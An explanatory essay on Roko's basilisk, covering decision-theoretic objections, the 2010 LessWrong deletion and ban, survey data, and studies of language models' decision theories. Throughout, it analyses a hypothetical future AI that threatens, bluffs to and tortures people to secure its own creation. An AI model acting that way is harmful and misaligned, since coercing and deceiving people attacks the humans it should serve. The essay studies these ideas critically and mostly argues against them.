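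The argument is easier to examine with two agents, Alice and Bob, who live at different times. Alice comes first and has a large sum of money that she can leave to Bob. Bob's program makes him do things Alice likes if she leaves him the money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she has read his program, so she knows what he will do if she keeps the money. This gives her a reason to leave it to him, even though he doesn't exist yet.

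If Bob followed causal decision theory (CDT), Alice would have nothing to fear, because she could see in his program that he wouldn't punish her for a choice she had already made. Under a logical decision theory, Bob can reason that Alice is running his decision procedure in her head when she models him accurately. Her prediction and his decision then match for the same reason two working calculators display the same sum, so he may treat a decision to punish as also determining what she expected.

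Each of the main objections to Roko's argument rejects something that this story takes for granted.

| In the story | The objection | Step it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bob carries out his threat | Alice has already paid or refused, so punishing her gains him nothing | 4 |
| Alice has read Bob's program | Nobody can read the program of an AI that doesn't exist yet | 3 |
| Alice is certain that Bob will exist | Many other AIs might exist instead, and want other things | 3 |
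| Alice pays because of the threat | She could refuse all such threats, leaving Bob no reason to make them | 3 |
| Bob is willing to harm Alice | A benevolent AI would not be | 5 |

The objections can also support one another. Yudkowsky argued that if Alice couldn't read the AI's program, the AI would do best to let her believe in the punishment and then not carry it out.

The story also leaves out two features of Roko's case. Bob will exist whether or not Alice pays him, whereas Roko's AI will exist only if people build it. Roko's case also involves many people. If Bob needed help from many people, including Alice, they could all escape by refusing, but each would have to worry that the others might give in. This is a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma.

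The other feature is that Alice might be dead by the time Bob exists. In Roko's scenario, the AI might predict what people did by simulating them, and then punish the simulations. RationalWiki's editors say the threat then works only on people who regard a perfect copy of themselves as themselves, a view that Yudkowsky defended and many LessWrong readers shared. Without that view, they argue, nobody would regard the punishment as her own, so the AI would have no incentive to inflict it. This goes too far, because some of the people Roko had in mind could still be alive when the AI arrived, and a person might give in to the threat to stop an AI torturing someone exactly like her, even if she didn't think the victim would be her.

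The science fiction writer Charles Stross raised a different objection, also reported on RationalWiki. If the AI came about through a long series of programs, each improving on the last, people today would be only distant ancestors of its creators. Blaming them for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him. This objection weakens the third step, because the less difference a person can make to when the AI arrives, the less the AI can gain by threatening her. It fails as an argument about blame, because Roko's AI punishes people to influence them, not because they deserve it.

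### Deletion, ban and explanation

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, partly in capitals, not to think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He recommended ignoring all such threats, and doubted that anyone, himself included, knew enough to be in danger. Within four hours, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he had deleted the post and its entire discussion. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything else in it was false.

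Yudkowsky also banned the topic until October 2015, and moderators removed comments that mentioned it. One user protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time he saw a post censored. He said he would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation. This was an ordinary threat rather than an acausal one, since the two sides were communicating directly, and Yudkowsky didn't give in to it.

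Roko deleted everything he had written and left. A few months later he came back briefly to say he wished he had never come across the ideas that led him to the argument, or even the link that first got him interested in the future of AI. He thought he had exposed himself to a great deal of potential harm, even after allowing for its low probability, which he put at about 1 in 500.

A commenter had compared the post to David Langford's 1988 short story "BLIT", in which people die from looking at an image called a basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills with a glance. Users at first called the post "the Forbidden Post", and one of them coined "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

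In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had shouted at Roko because he was shocked that Roko would promptly publish an idea he believed would get its readers tortured. He said he had never thought Roko's scenario would work, but he feared that some variant of it might survive the obvious objections. Since knowing about such an idea could not benefit anyone, he saw no reason to leave the post up. He admitted that he should have made clear that his anger didn't mean he agreed with Roko.

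His comment in 2010 supports part of this account. In it, he doubted that anyone could think about such an AI in enough detail, and he gave people's nightmares as one reason for the ban. But he didn't distinguish between Roko's scenario and its variants, and he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things. A reader who saw only that comment and the deletions could reasonably have concluded that he thought the argument might be right.

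### How many people believed it?

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, claiming that LessWrong's users believed that knowing about the idea made it more likely to come true. The editor had inferred this from what Yudkowsky wrote. The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main public account of the affair for several years. Meanwhile, LessWrong's users could not discuss the argument or explain their views of it on their own site.

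In July 2014 *Slate* published David Auerbach's *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*, which brought the story to a much wider audience. Auerbach described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by the basilisk and wrote that at least some of them accepted all its assumptions. He gave no figures and had little evidence beyond the behavior of Yudkowsky and the moderators. He was more careful about Yudkowsky's motives, writing that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk existed or ever would, but thought the idea itself was dangerous. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation a few weeks later.

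The argument distressed some people. One person at the institute had nightmares, and some LessWrong readers emailed RationalWiki's editors because they couldn't stop worrying about the argument even though they knew it was silly. The editors started the separate article partly to help these readers. We can't tell from these cases how common such reactions were. Gwern Branwen, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, thought that only a few users took the argument very seriously, and most of the comments on the original post seem to have rejected it.

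The best figures come from a 2016 survey of people who read LessWrong or had moved on to related sites. Of the 1,469 who were asked whether Roko's argument was correct and answered, 1,055 (71.8%) thought it was not. Another 339 (23.1%) accepted it but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 75 (5.1%) simply called it correct. The last figure may be too high, because eight of the 75 had said earlier in the survey that they had heard of the argument but didn't know what it was, and a few per cent of people will agree with almost anything in a survey. The survey's organiser regretted not including an absurd question to measure this effect.

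More people had worried about the argument than believed it. The survey found that 8.8% had felt some anxiety about it, and another 11.8% had, but only because they worried about everything. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* cites these figures as evidence of continuing concern, but notes that the respondents were self-selected and so may not be typical. Of the 804 people who reported how long their longest spell of worrying lasted, 711 chose an hour or less. Thirteen chose a month or more, which is a serious harm even though it was rare.

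The survey is also relevant to the suspicion that the institute profited from the argument. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but they gave only about 5% of the total, roughly in proportion to their numbers. People who worry about AI in general are probably more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk, which could explain the higher donation rate.

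### Was it right to suppress the argument?

An information hazard is true or believed information that can harm people by being known. Roko's argument could be an information hazard in two ways. If it or some variant is sound, people who understand it are in danger from a future AI. If it is unsound, it can still frighten people who half believe it. In 2014, Yudkowsky defended the deletion by appealing to the first danger, but his deletion notice had relied mainly on the second, which is much easier to establish.

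Yudkowsky didn't need to think the danger likely to justify deleting the post, because it could hurt some readers and, as far as he could see, help none. Roko's position was odder, since by his own reasoning he was endangering everyone who read the post. In his defense, a warning about a flawed plan for AI does benefit people if it persuades someone to change the plan. But he could have given that warning privately, and without telling readers that they were now possible targets.

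The ban failed and made the argument famous, as attempts at suppression sometimes do (the Streisand effect). By 2016, nearly three-quarters of the survey's respondents knew what the thought experiment was. Of those who said where they had read the argument, only about a fifth named Roko's post, and almost as many named RationalWiki. Others had found it on Reddit, in news articles or through the webcomic *xkcd*, so most had read it somewhere the ban didn't apply.

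The ban also made things worse for the people it was meant to protect. The deleted discussions were full of counterarguments, so people who were already frightened could no longer easily find reasons not to be. Some readers took Yudkowsky's alarm itself as evidence. In the 2016 survey, 13% thought that arguments like Roko's were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, more than twice the share who called his argument correct. A respondent quoted in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* said that fixating on how ridiculous the basilisk was had stopped most people from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade.

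Deleting the post was not necessarily a mistake. If Yudkowsky had removed it quietly, without the shouting and the long ban, few people might have heard of it. A LessWrong user later pointed out that successful censorship goes unnoticed, so the cases we know about are bound to be failures. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "information hazard", advised that the best response is often to carry on as though no hazard existed. That advice suits this case, because the idea had already appeared on a public website and the reaction to it was more interesting than the idea itself.

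### Religion, fear and the argument in 2026

RationalWiki's editors suggest that much of the story makes more sense if one reads "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". The anthropologist Beth Singler made a scholarly case for the comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), published in the journal *Implicit Religion*. Implicit religion refers to commitments that have a religious form, though the people who hold them may not think of them as religious. Singler claims that examples include Roko's argument and other thought experiments about the singularity, the moment when AI is supposed to surpass human intelligence and transform the world. Roko's post has obvious parallels with religion, including an all-powerful judge, punishment for those who knew and did too little, and a cheap way to escape it. These parallels help explain why the idea took hold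 of some people who thought of themselves as strictly rational. They don't show whether any of the five steps is false, since an argument can resemble a religious one and still be sound.

In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger whose associates are known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which she said she had come to believe that a coalition of all unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is nearly the opposite of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for not trying hard enough. Speaking about the group's beliefs about AI in general, Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the newspaper that seeing AI as certain to bring either utopia or universal death was already part of the way towards the dynamics of a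 doomsday cult. Her remark and LaSota's writing are evidence of what people in the group believed, but they don't establish that Roko's argument caused anything the group did.

People still mostly cite the argument in its reversed form. One example is Albert Burneko's Defector column *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), written after two engineers at the AI company Anthropic posted that they sincerely believed AI could kill everyone. In his summary, the AI punishes people who foresaw it and opposed it or refused to take part, so the wise course is to help build it. Burneko calls this an evil enticement to give up on human intention, because it treats the future as settled and leaves people only to adapt. He accuses people in the AI industry of wanting the public to accept the technology as inevitable in the same way. His objection is a good one against the argument he describes, but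 Roko would not have disputed it. Roko raised the threat to persuade people to build a different AI, which assumes that they are free to choose.

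## Would a future AI gain anything by carrying out the punishment?

A fine for speeding can't undo the offence, but it discourages that driver, and others who hear of it, from speeding in future. Punishment by Roko's AI would have no such purpose. The AI's goal is for people to help create it, and it would already exist by the time it could punish anyone. Tracking down people who had given too little and making them suffer would use up resources without making its creation happen any sooner.

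Several of Roko's first readers objected that a future AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone, and in 2014 Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument. The problem is follow-through, which means carrying out a threat or promise when the behaviour it was meant to influence is already past.

The objection is decisive for an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT). Such an AI could still have ordinary reasons to hurt people, such as making the living fear it or satisfying a desire for revenge that its builders gave it. But those reasons wouldn't depend on anyone having predicted its conduct, so they don't support Roko's argument.

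Under logical decision theories, the AI might still have a reason to carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky pointed out that most challenges to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma are also, implicitly, challenges to the objection that the punishment comes too late. Someone who would cooperate with her own copy, or leave the £1,000 in Newcomb's problem, already accepts that a choice can be worth making because of a link that isn't causal. She can't dismiss the punishment on timing alone, so she has to ask whether a policy of punishing would bring in enough help to make punishing worthwhile.

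### When a policy of punishing pays

Let B be the value to the AI of one person's help, and c the cost to it of punishing one person who doesn't help. Let h0 be the chance that a person helps if the AI's policy is to leave everyone alone, and h1 the chance that she helps if its policy is to punish. The average value of each policy, per person, is:

- leave everyone alone: h0B
- punish those who don't help: h1B − (1 − h1)c

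The second is larger when (h1 − h0)B > (1 − h1)c. The left side is the value of the extra help, and the right side is the expected loss from punishing the people who still don't help.

Suppose B is 100, c is 1 and h0 is 0.10, so that leaving everyone alone is worth 10 per person. If the policy of punishing raises the chance of help to 0.12, it is worth 12 − 0.88 = 11.12 per person, which is better than leaving everyone alone. If the chance stays at 0.10, the policy is worth only 9.1. It breaks even when h1, the chance of help under the policy, is 11/101, or about 0.109, so the AI needs to raise the chance of help by about 0.9 percentage points.

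In general, the rise has to exceed (1 − h0)c/(B + c). The table shows how this threshold depends on the ratio of B to c when one person in ten would help anyway.

| Value of help ÷ cost of punishing (B/c) | Rise needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 10 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 |

The higher the ratio, the fewer people the policy has to win over for the AI to gain from it. If the ratio were 10,000, the AI would gain even if the policy won over only one person in 10,000. A very powerful AI might need very few resources to punish people, so the objection that punishment wastes resources is not enough on its own.

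But the increase in help needed to make punishment worthwhile never falls to zero, and the threat could reduce help instead. If it made people hostile to the project, h1 would be lower than h0, and the AI would lose that help as well as the resources it spent on punishment. How far h1 can differ from h0 depends on how well people can predict the AI and on whether they refuse to give in to threats.

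The AI's only loss from the policy comes from punishing people who don't help, so it would lose nothing if everyone obeyed the threat. In the example with h1 at 0.12, the AI has to punish 88 people in every hundred to gain two extra helpers. If only a tenth of the people it punished had ever thought about the AI, the threat would raise the average chance of helping by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, and the policy would leave the AI worse off. Roko's exemption for people who had never considered the risks therefore makes sense from the AI's point of view.

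With 1,000 potential helpers, the policy brings in 20 extra people, whose help is worth 2,000. The punishments then use up 880, leaving a net gain of 1,120. But following through is hard because the AI receives the 2,000 before it punishes anyone, so punishing people at that point gains it nothing and loses it 880.

### Why the AI would rather bluff

The AI would do even better if people helped because they believed in the punishment and the AI then punished nobody, since it would also keep the 880. This is Yudkowsky's second objection. He compares the AI to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who convinces her opponent that she will return cooperation and then defects.

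Fear alone gives the AI no reason to punish, because a bluff could frighten people just as much. Suppose frightening articles raise the chance that a person helps from 10% to 12%, but nobody can tell what the AI would really do. The chance is then 12% whether or not the AI punishes, so h1 and h0 are both 0.12. Punishing lowers the AI's expected payoff by 0.88 per person and gains it nothing. People's expectations can justify the punishment only if they would have been different had the AI's actual policy been different.

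Now suppose each person has probability d of seeing through a bluff, and anyone who does is no more likely to help than if she had never heard of the threat. Bluffing is then worth 12 − 2d per person. Punishing is worth 11.12, so it beats bluffing only when d is above 0.44. If each punishment reduced the AI's payoff by only a tenth as much, punishing would beat bluffing whenever d was above 0.044.

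A good enough predictor would foresee the bluff, just as it would foresee cheating in an acausal trade. Yudkowsky thought that people knew far too little about such an AI to foresee its bluff, even if they tried.

Yudkowsky also noticed a difference between trades and threats. Two AIs that both want to cooperate have good reason to show each other how they work, and might manage to rule out cheating. The target of a threat has no such reason, because if she managed to find out whether the AI would really punish her, she would give it the motive it had lacked. He was reluctant to explain this obstacle publicly, in case somebody found a way around it.

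### Paying after losing the toss

Even if enough people could tell a real threat from a bluff, the AI would still have to carry out the punishment after learning how everyone had behaved. This resembles a case in which a predictor asks an agent for $100 after she loses a coin toss. If she had won, the predictor would have paid her $10,000, provided she was the kind of agent who pays when she loses. Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a few months before Dai used it.

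Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. An agent who knew about the game in advance could commit herself to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused. Nesov rules this out by having her first hear of the game after she has lost, so only her own way of reasoning can make her pay. She will never meet the predictor again, and Nesov suggests assuming that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of reality, so that she can't take comfort in many other versions of her collecting the money.

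One reader offered a more familiar version. While you are out, a friend buys you a $100 lottery ticket when only two tickets are left and one of them will win $10,000. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Two people said they would pay him. Others pointed out that you would have ordinary causal reasons to pay, such as keeping the friendship and encouraging him to do the same again. Without those reasons, the intuition that you should pay is much weaker.

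An updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging game. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, it is unclear whether timeless decision theory recommends paying, although Yudkowsky has argued for paying if the game keeps recurring. This is a problem for Roko, who relied on timeless decision theory. Even if that theory lets an AI cooperate with a copy, it may not recommend punishing somebody who has already failed to help.

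When someone hasn't helped, the AI is in the same position as the agent who lost the toss in Nesov's case. The threat has failed to influence that person, so punishing them gains nothing. The only reason to do it is that a policy of punishing looked better before anyone knew what that person would do. Nesov's agent was alive before the toss and can ask what she would have wanted then, but the AI did not exist when people were deciding whether to help it. To follow through, it would have to be updateless back to a point before its own creation, judging its policy by probabilities it never held and treating as undecided some facts that were settled before it first ran.

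An AI that was updateless only from the moment it was switched on would pay in a counterfactual mugging if the coin was tossed the next day. But it would treat everything before that moment as settled, so it would have no reason to punish anyone for what they had done earlier.

An AI that was updateless from further back would not necessarily punish either. Readers of Nesov's post invented a rival predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the original request. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of the original predictor, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33. An AI choosing its policy from before its creation would likewise have to consider everyone who might respond to that policy, including people who would refuse to build an AI that tortures its supporters.

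MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by two features that functional decision theory (FDT) combines. One is whether the agent is updateless, and the other is the kind of link between choices and outcomes that it takes into account. Their scheme yields six theories. Applied to an AI that knows who helped it, and whose targets had to predict it before it existed, they give these results:

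| Link the AI acts on | Takes what it has learned as given | Updateless from before its creation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Doesn't punish | Punishes if the policy pays |
| Causal | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish |
| Logical (as in FDT) | Doesn't punish | Punishes if the policy pays |

Under the theories in the middle column, the AI would not punish, because it already knows the outcome that its choice was supposed to be evidence about. An evidential theorist takes both boxes for the same reason when she can see the million. The updateless form of CDT is a less obvious case, because an agent following it does leave the £1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. There the predictor has examined the agent, so the agent's disposition causes the prediction. The same agent would defect against a twin, because neither twin's disposition causes the other's. Roko's AI is in the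 twin's position, since nobody could examine it before it existed.

The middle column has one possible exception. An AI that followed evidential decision theory (EDT) and didn't yet know how many people had helped could treat its decision to punish as evidence that people had foreseen the punishment and given more, just as it would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. But to be unsure of this, it would have to know remarkably little about its own history.

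### Could the AI commit itself?

Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punishing people. Agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) can have reason to precommit. In Newcomb's problem, for example, they would commit to taking one box if they could do so before the predictor examined them.

A program that can edit its own code can bind itself to a promise without outside enforcement. An AI that followed CDT and expected to meet many predictors would have good reason to rewrite itself to follow whatever policy it would have wanted them to foresee. It might then seem to have become the kind of AI that punishes.

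But it would choose the new code by asking what effects the rewrite would have. Suppose one predictor scans the AI on Sunday, the AI rewrites itself on Monday, and another predictor scans it on Tuesday. On Wednesday each predictor presents it with a pair of Newcomb's boxes. The rewrite can affect what the second predictor sees, so the AI writes code that takes only one box from that predictor. The code takes both boxes from the first predictor, because the rewrite can't change Sunday's scan and leaving a box behind would give up £1,000 for nothing.

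The relevant time is when the predictor gathered its information. If it scanned the AI on Sunday but didn't make its prediction until Tuesday, the rewrite would still come too late.

Everyone who might have helped to create Roko's AI made their predictions before it existed, and so before it could rewrite its own code. An AI that started out following CDT would therefore gain nothing by adding code to punish them, and neither would one that followed EDT and knew what they had done. For an AI to punish for Roko's reason, its design or training would have to make it care, from the moment it first ran, about predictions made before its creation. Its builders could arrange this on purpose or leave it out.

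### What language models suggest about future AIs

Nobody knows which decision theory a future superintelligence would follow, or whether it would follow any theory consistently. The best available evidence comes from language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others released a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence of how similar agents behave.

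Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a version with 537 questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories, for instance by asking what CDT would recommend in a given case. Guessing would score 40%. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box. The 2024 study found that models which understood the theories better tended to prefer the choices EDT recommends. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) reports that one-boxing was associated with higher scores on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote on models' answers.

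Those models are well out of date, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reproduces the finding on the company's recent models. Giving a model more computing power to think with raised both its understanding and its agreement with EDT.

The dataset measures agreement only with EDT and CDT, so it can't show whether models are really following a logical theory such as FDT. To look into this, Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it thought that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT ten times. No expert had checked whether Mythos 5 was right about what FDT recommends, but the results suggest that it leans towards FDT rather than EDT.

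Informal tests suggest the same. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025), every model tested chose one box. None cited FDT, though some reasoned in a similar way and others preferred EDT. The 2026 follow-up added the smoking lesion, a case much like Nozick's example of the scholar's gene. In this case, a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless. The models took one box and chose to smoke, the combination that the logical theories recommend.

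A model's stated views on decision theory may not match how it plays a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100%, then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting as similarity rose further. Each result comes from only ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

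Judging by their written reasoning, the models that cooperated mostly thought cooperation was best for themselves, and they seldom appealed to the good of both players. As the similarity rose, more of them reasoned like Hofstadter's superrational players. But some models were too easily convinced that a link existed. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. An AI that made this kind of mistake might punish people because it wrongly believed that their predictions had depended on its policy. The pay-off condition shows when punishment would benefit an AI, but an AI could still misapply it.

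Training could also push models towards CDT. Anthropic cites an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning may favour CDT because it strengthens whatever actions cause high reward. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned nothing. If only one player defected, it gained 2 points and the other lost 1.

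For each problem they sampled 16 attempts, scored each one against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If half the attempts cooperate, the defectors average about 1.07 points and the cooperators about −0.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though the copies would do better if they all cooperated. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say causal decision theory (CDT) was correct. On the 130 questions about attitudes, 24 answers moved from the choice favored by evidential decision theory (EDT) to CDT's, and two moved the other way.

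This shows that such training can change both how a model plays and its views in abstract discussion. It doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect, because developers are unlikely to train their models on many games like these. For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

These results make it hard to dismiss Roko's argument on the ground that any AI would follow CDT, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would carry out the punishment. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the model doesn't know what the other player has done, so EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. To resemble Roko's AI, a model would have to learn that a person had ignored a threat and then use resources to punish her anyway. Only a few of the dataset's questions, such as versions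 of counterfactual mugging, distinguish EDT from the updateless theories. A chatbot that endorses FDT in a philosophical discussion may still refuse to torture someone.

### Would a humane AI punish anyone?

An AI that didn't care about people would count only the resources it spent on punishing them, but Roko's AI was supposed to have humane values, so it would also count the victim's suffering. If that made c equal to 50 in the earlier example, with B still 100, the threat would have to raise the chance of help from 10% to 40% to break even. If one person's punishment were as bad as another's help was good (c = 100), the chance would have to rise to 55%.

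A humane AI might also have more to gain. If it saved 150 lives for each donor it punished, as in the earlier example, the policy would do more good than harm as long as one punishment was less bad than 150 deaths. A short or mild punishment would easily be less bad than that, but it would frighten fewer people. A harsher one would raise both h1 and c. Roko imagined a living hell, and if it lasted long enough, c could exceed any fixed benefit.

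Humane values may not work by adding up lives and suffering in this way. Most people think some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a higher-stakes version in which the predictor would have revealed how to build a safe AI if the coin had landed the other way, but now asks you to murder 15 people. Someone answered that he would do it, "of course". Another reader replied that anyone who seemed to face this choice was more likely to have gone insane than to be really facing it. Similarly, if a humane AI concluded from an argument about old predictions that it should torture charitable donors, it would have good reason to suspect a mistake in the argument or in itself.

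A humane AI's threat would also be harder to believe. People who expected the AI to be humane would expect it to spare them, so the threat would not make them more likely to help, and the punishment would cause suffering with no benefit to outweigh it.

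## Can a person predict a future AI well enough for the threat to work?

A policy of punishing people is worthwhile only if it brings in more help than leaving everyone alone. Roko's AI can't announce its policy to the people it wants to influence, because they act before it exists. It can influence them only through what they expect it to do, so the threat depends on how well they can predict its policy.

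In Newcomb's problem, a powerful predictor studies a weaker chooser and predicts the choice. The chooser needs to know only the predictor's record. Roko's scenario reverses these roles. People have to predict an AI that they have never observed and that knows far more than they do.

The AI's intelligence can't make up for people's ignorance about it. Suppose it learns from old emails that in 2026 Alice predicted it would punish her. If she would have predicted the same of an AI that was going to leave everyone alone, its actual policy didn't affect her prediction. A perfect simulation of Alice wouldn't help either, because the simulated Alice would have the same vague idea of the AI as the original. If the AI told the simulation its real policy, the simulation would no longer show what the original Alice did. In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob could influence Alice because she had read his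 program, and it didn't matter how much he knew about her.

### How much prediction is enough?

Let a be the chance that a person concludes "it punishes" when the AI's policy really is to punish, and b the chance that she concludes this when its policy is to leave everyone alone. Let d be the amount by which this conclusion raises her chance of helping. The first policy then adds ad to her chance of helping and the second adds bd. The difference is her responsiveness, which is how much her chance of helping changes with the AI's actual policy:

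responsiveness = (a − b)d

Suppose a is 0.51, b is 0.50 and d is 0.5. About half of all people expect punishment, and expecting it makes them much more likely to help. But they are barely better than chance at telling an AI that punishes from one that doesn't, so responsiveness is 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. In the earlier example, where help was worth 100 times what the AI lost by punishing someone, the AI needed a rise of about 0.9 points to break even. The threshold is a little lower here, because fear makes more people help whether or not the AI punishes, which leaves fewer to punish. If one in ten of those who expect no punishment would help anyway, the threshold is 0.64 points, so a rise of half a point is still too small for the AI to break even.

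With the same figures for fear, the AI would gain by punishing if help were worth more than about 129 times what the AI loses by carrying out a punishment. The table shows how large a − b has to be for punishing to be worthwhile at different values of that ratio, if b and d are both 0.5.

| Value of help ÷ cost of punishing (B/c) | Smallest a − b at which punishing pays, in percentage points |
|---|---|
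| 100 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00013 |

Very valuable help makes up for weak prediction, as the million does in Newcomb's problem. A critic of Roko's argument therefore has to show that people's conclusions about a superintelligent AI hardly depend on its policy at all, not just that people are bad at predicting it. Some people claim this. A LessWrong user has recalled someone asking Nate Soares whether an AI could put the chance that punishing a person was worthwhile below something like one in a trillion trillion. Soares answered flatly that it could.

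The value of d is also uncertain, and 0.5 is probably far too high. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong discussion, claimed that nobody had changed how much they invested in creating beneficial AI because of the basilisk. The same commenter had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely, though neither had got the idea from Roko. This is one person's experience, but better evidence is hard to find. If d were 0.01 instead of 0.5, punishing would benefit the AI only if it gained almost 9,000 times as much from help as it lost by carrying out a punishment. If the threat mostly made people angry, d would be negative, and better prediction would only make the policy worse for the AI.

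### The case that people know too little

Yudkowsky thought that people couldn't make themselves targets for a future AI's blackmail even if they tried. In a 2014 explanation reproduced in LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk*, he reasoned from his decision theory, under which two players doing their best to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma still can't unless each knows certain things about the other. If someone who wanted to be a target couldn't become one, a person who has only read about the idea and worried has little to fear.

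An AI with almost any goal would have some reason to want to exist, and people can work this out now. A commenter on *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* therefore went too far in writing that nobody could understand any motive of an AI that doesn't exist yet, because it won't be remotely like the AI people imagine. Even so, knowing what an AI wants doesn't tell people whether it will carry out a punishment that can no longer change what anyone did.

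A related objection is that there are too many possible agents to predict. One defender of acausal trade imagines a student of history who discovers an ancient civilisation that cared about apples being in particular places. She infers that its descendants may still exist, and would send $50 to her favourite charity if she put an apple in the right spot. A sceptical reader replied that such civilisations might make up one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of those that could exist, and wouldn't know that she existed or which charity she liked. He argued that there are more possible agents than atoms in the visible universe, so even a superintelligence couldn't work out what each of them would decide.

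Suppose a person facing Roko's threat has perfect insight into one in every hundred of the AIs that people might build, and can only guess about the rest. Averaged over all of them, a − b is 0.01, as in the first example. But if people build an AI she has insight into, a is 1 and b is 0. If they build any other, her guess is the same whatever that AI decides, so a − b is 0. The formula multiplies the value of her help by a − b, so that AI gains nothing by punishing her, however valuable her help would be.

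The argument is much weaker against Roko's AI than against traders in distant universes. People would build Roko's AI on this planet, perhaps within a few decades, and would probably train it on human writing, so there are far fewer possible AIs to consider than civilisations in a multiverse. People may still be unable to tell which of those AIs would punish.

### Can a rough prediction do the job?

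People often deal with later generations without simulating anyone. A woman who leaves a painting to a museum relies on curators who may not be born yet, and she needs only a rough idea of what curators are like. On this view, acausal trade is common, and requiring a detailed model of the AI for Roko's threat to work sets a stricter standard than anyone applies to bequests.

A rough prediction can be enough if it is better than chance. The woman can do better than chance because she can see how the museum has treated earlier gifts, and today's curators will train their replacements. The curators also have an ordinary causal reason to behave well, since other donors are watching. There is no similar record of how Roko's AI treats people who ignore its threats, because it hasn't made any. The behaviour of today's language models offers a little evidence about later systems, and the people who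 design an AI will know more about it than anyone else. But designers who could foresee that their AI would torture people could also change the design.

A reader commenting on *Acausal normalcy* recalls that Oesterheld reviewed studies of how well people cooperate by assuming that others think alike, and found mixed results. As the reader remembers it, such cooperation was unreliable with few participants, though there were arguments that it works in elections with a few million voters. If people have trouble predicting one another this way, they will probably find it harder to predict a superintelligence.

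A second reply is that Roko's scenario may be famous enough to be a focal point, an option that people who can't communicate each choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and most chose Grand Central Station. Perhaps people and a future AI will likewise both think of the basilisk without any contact.

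The scenario's fame may well help an AI and its targets think of the same threat, although versions disagree about whether the AI wants people to help build it or to donate more to reducing risk. But fame makes people more likely to expect punishment whether or not the AI will carry it out. In Schelling's example, two strangers trying to meet each want to be where the other expects them. The AI benefits if people expect punishment, but once they have helped or refused, it does better not to punish anyone, and the scenario's fame doesn't make it do what people expect.

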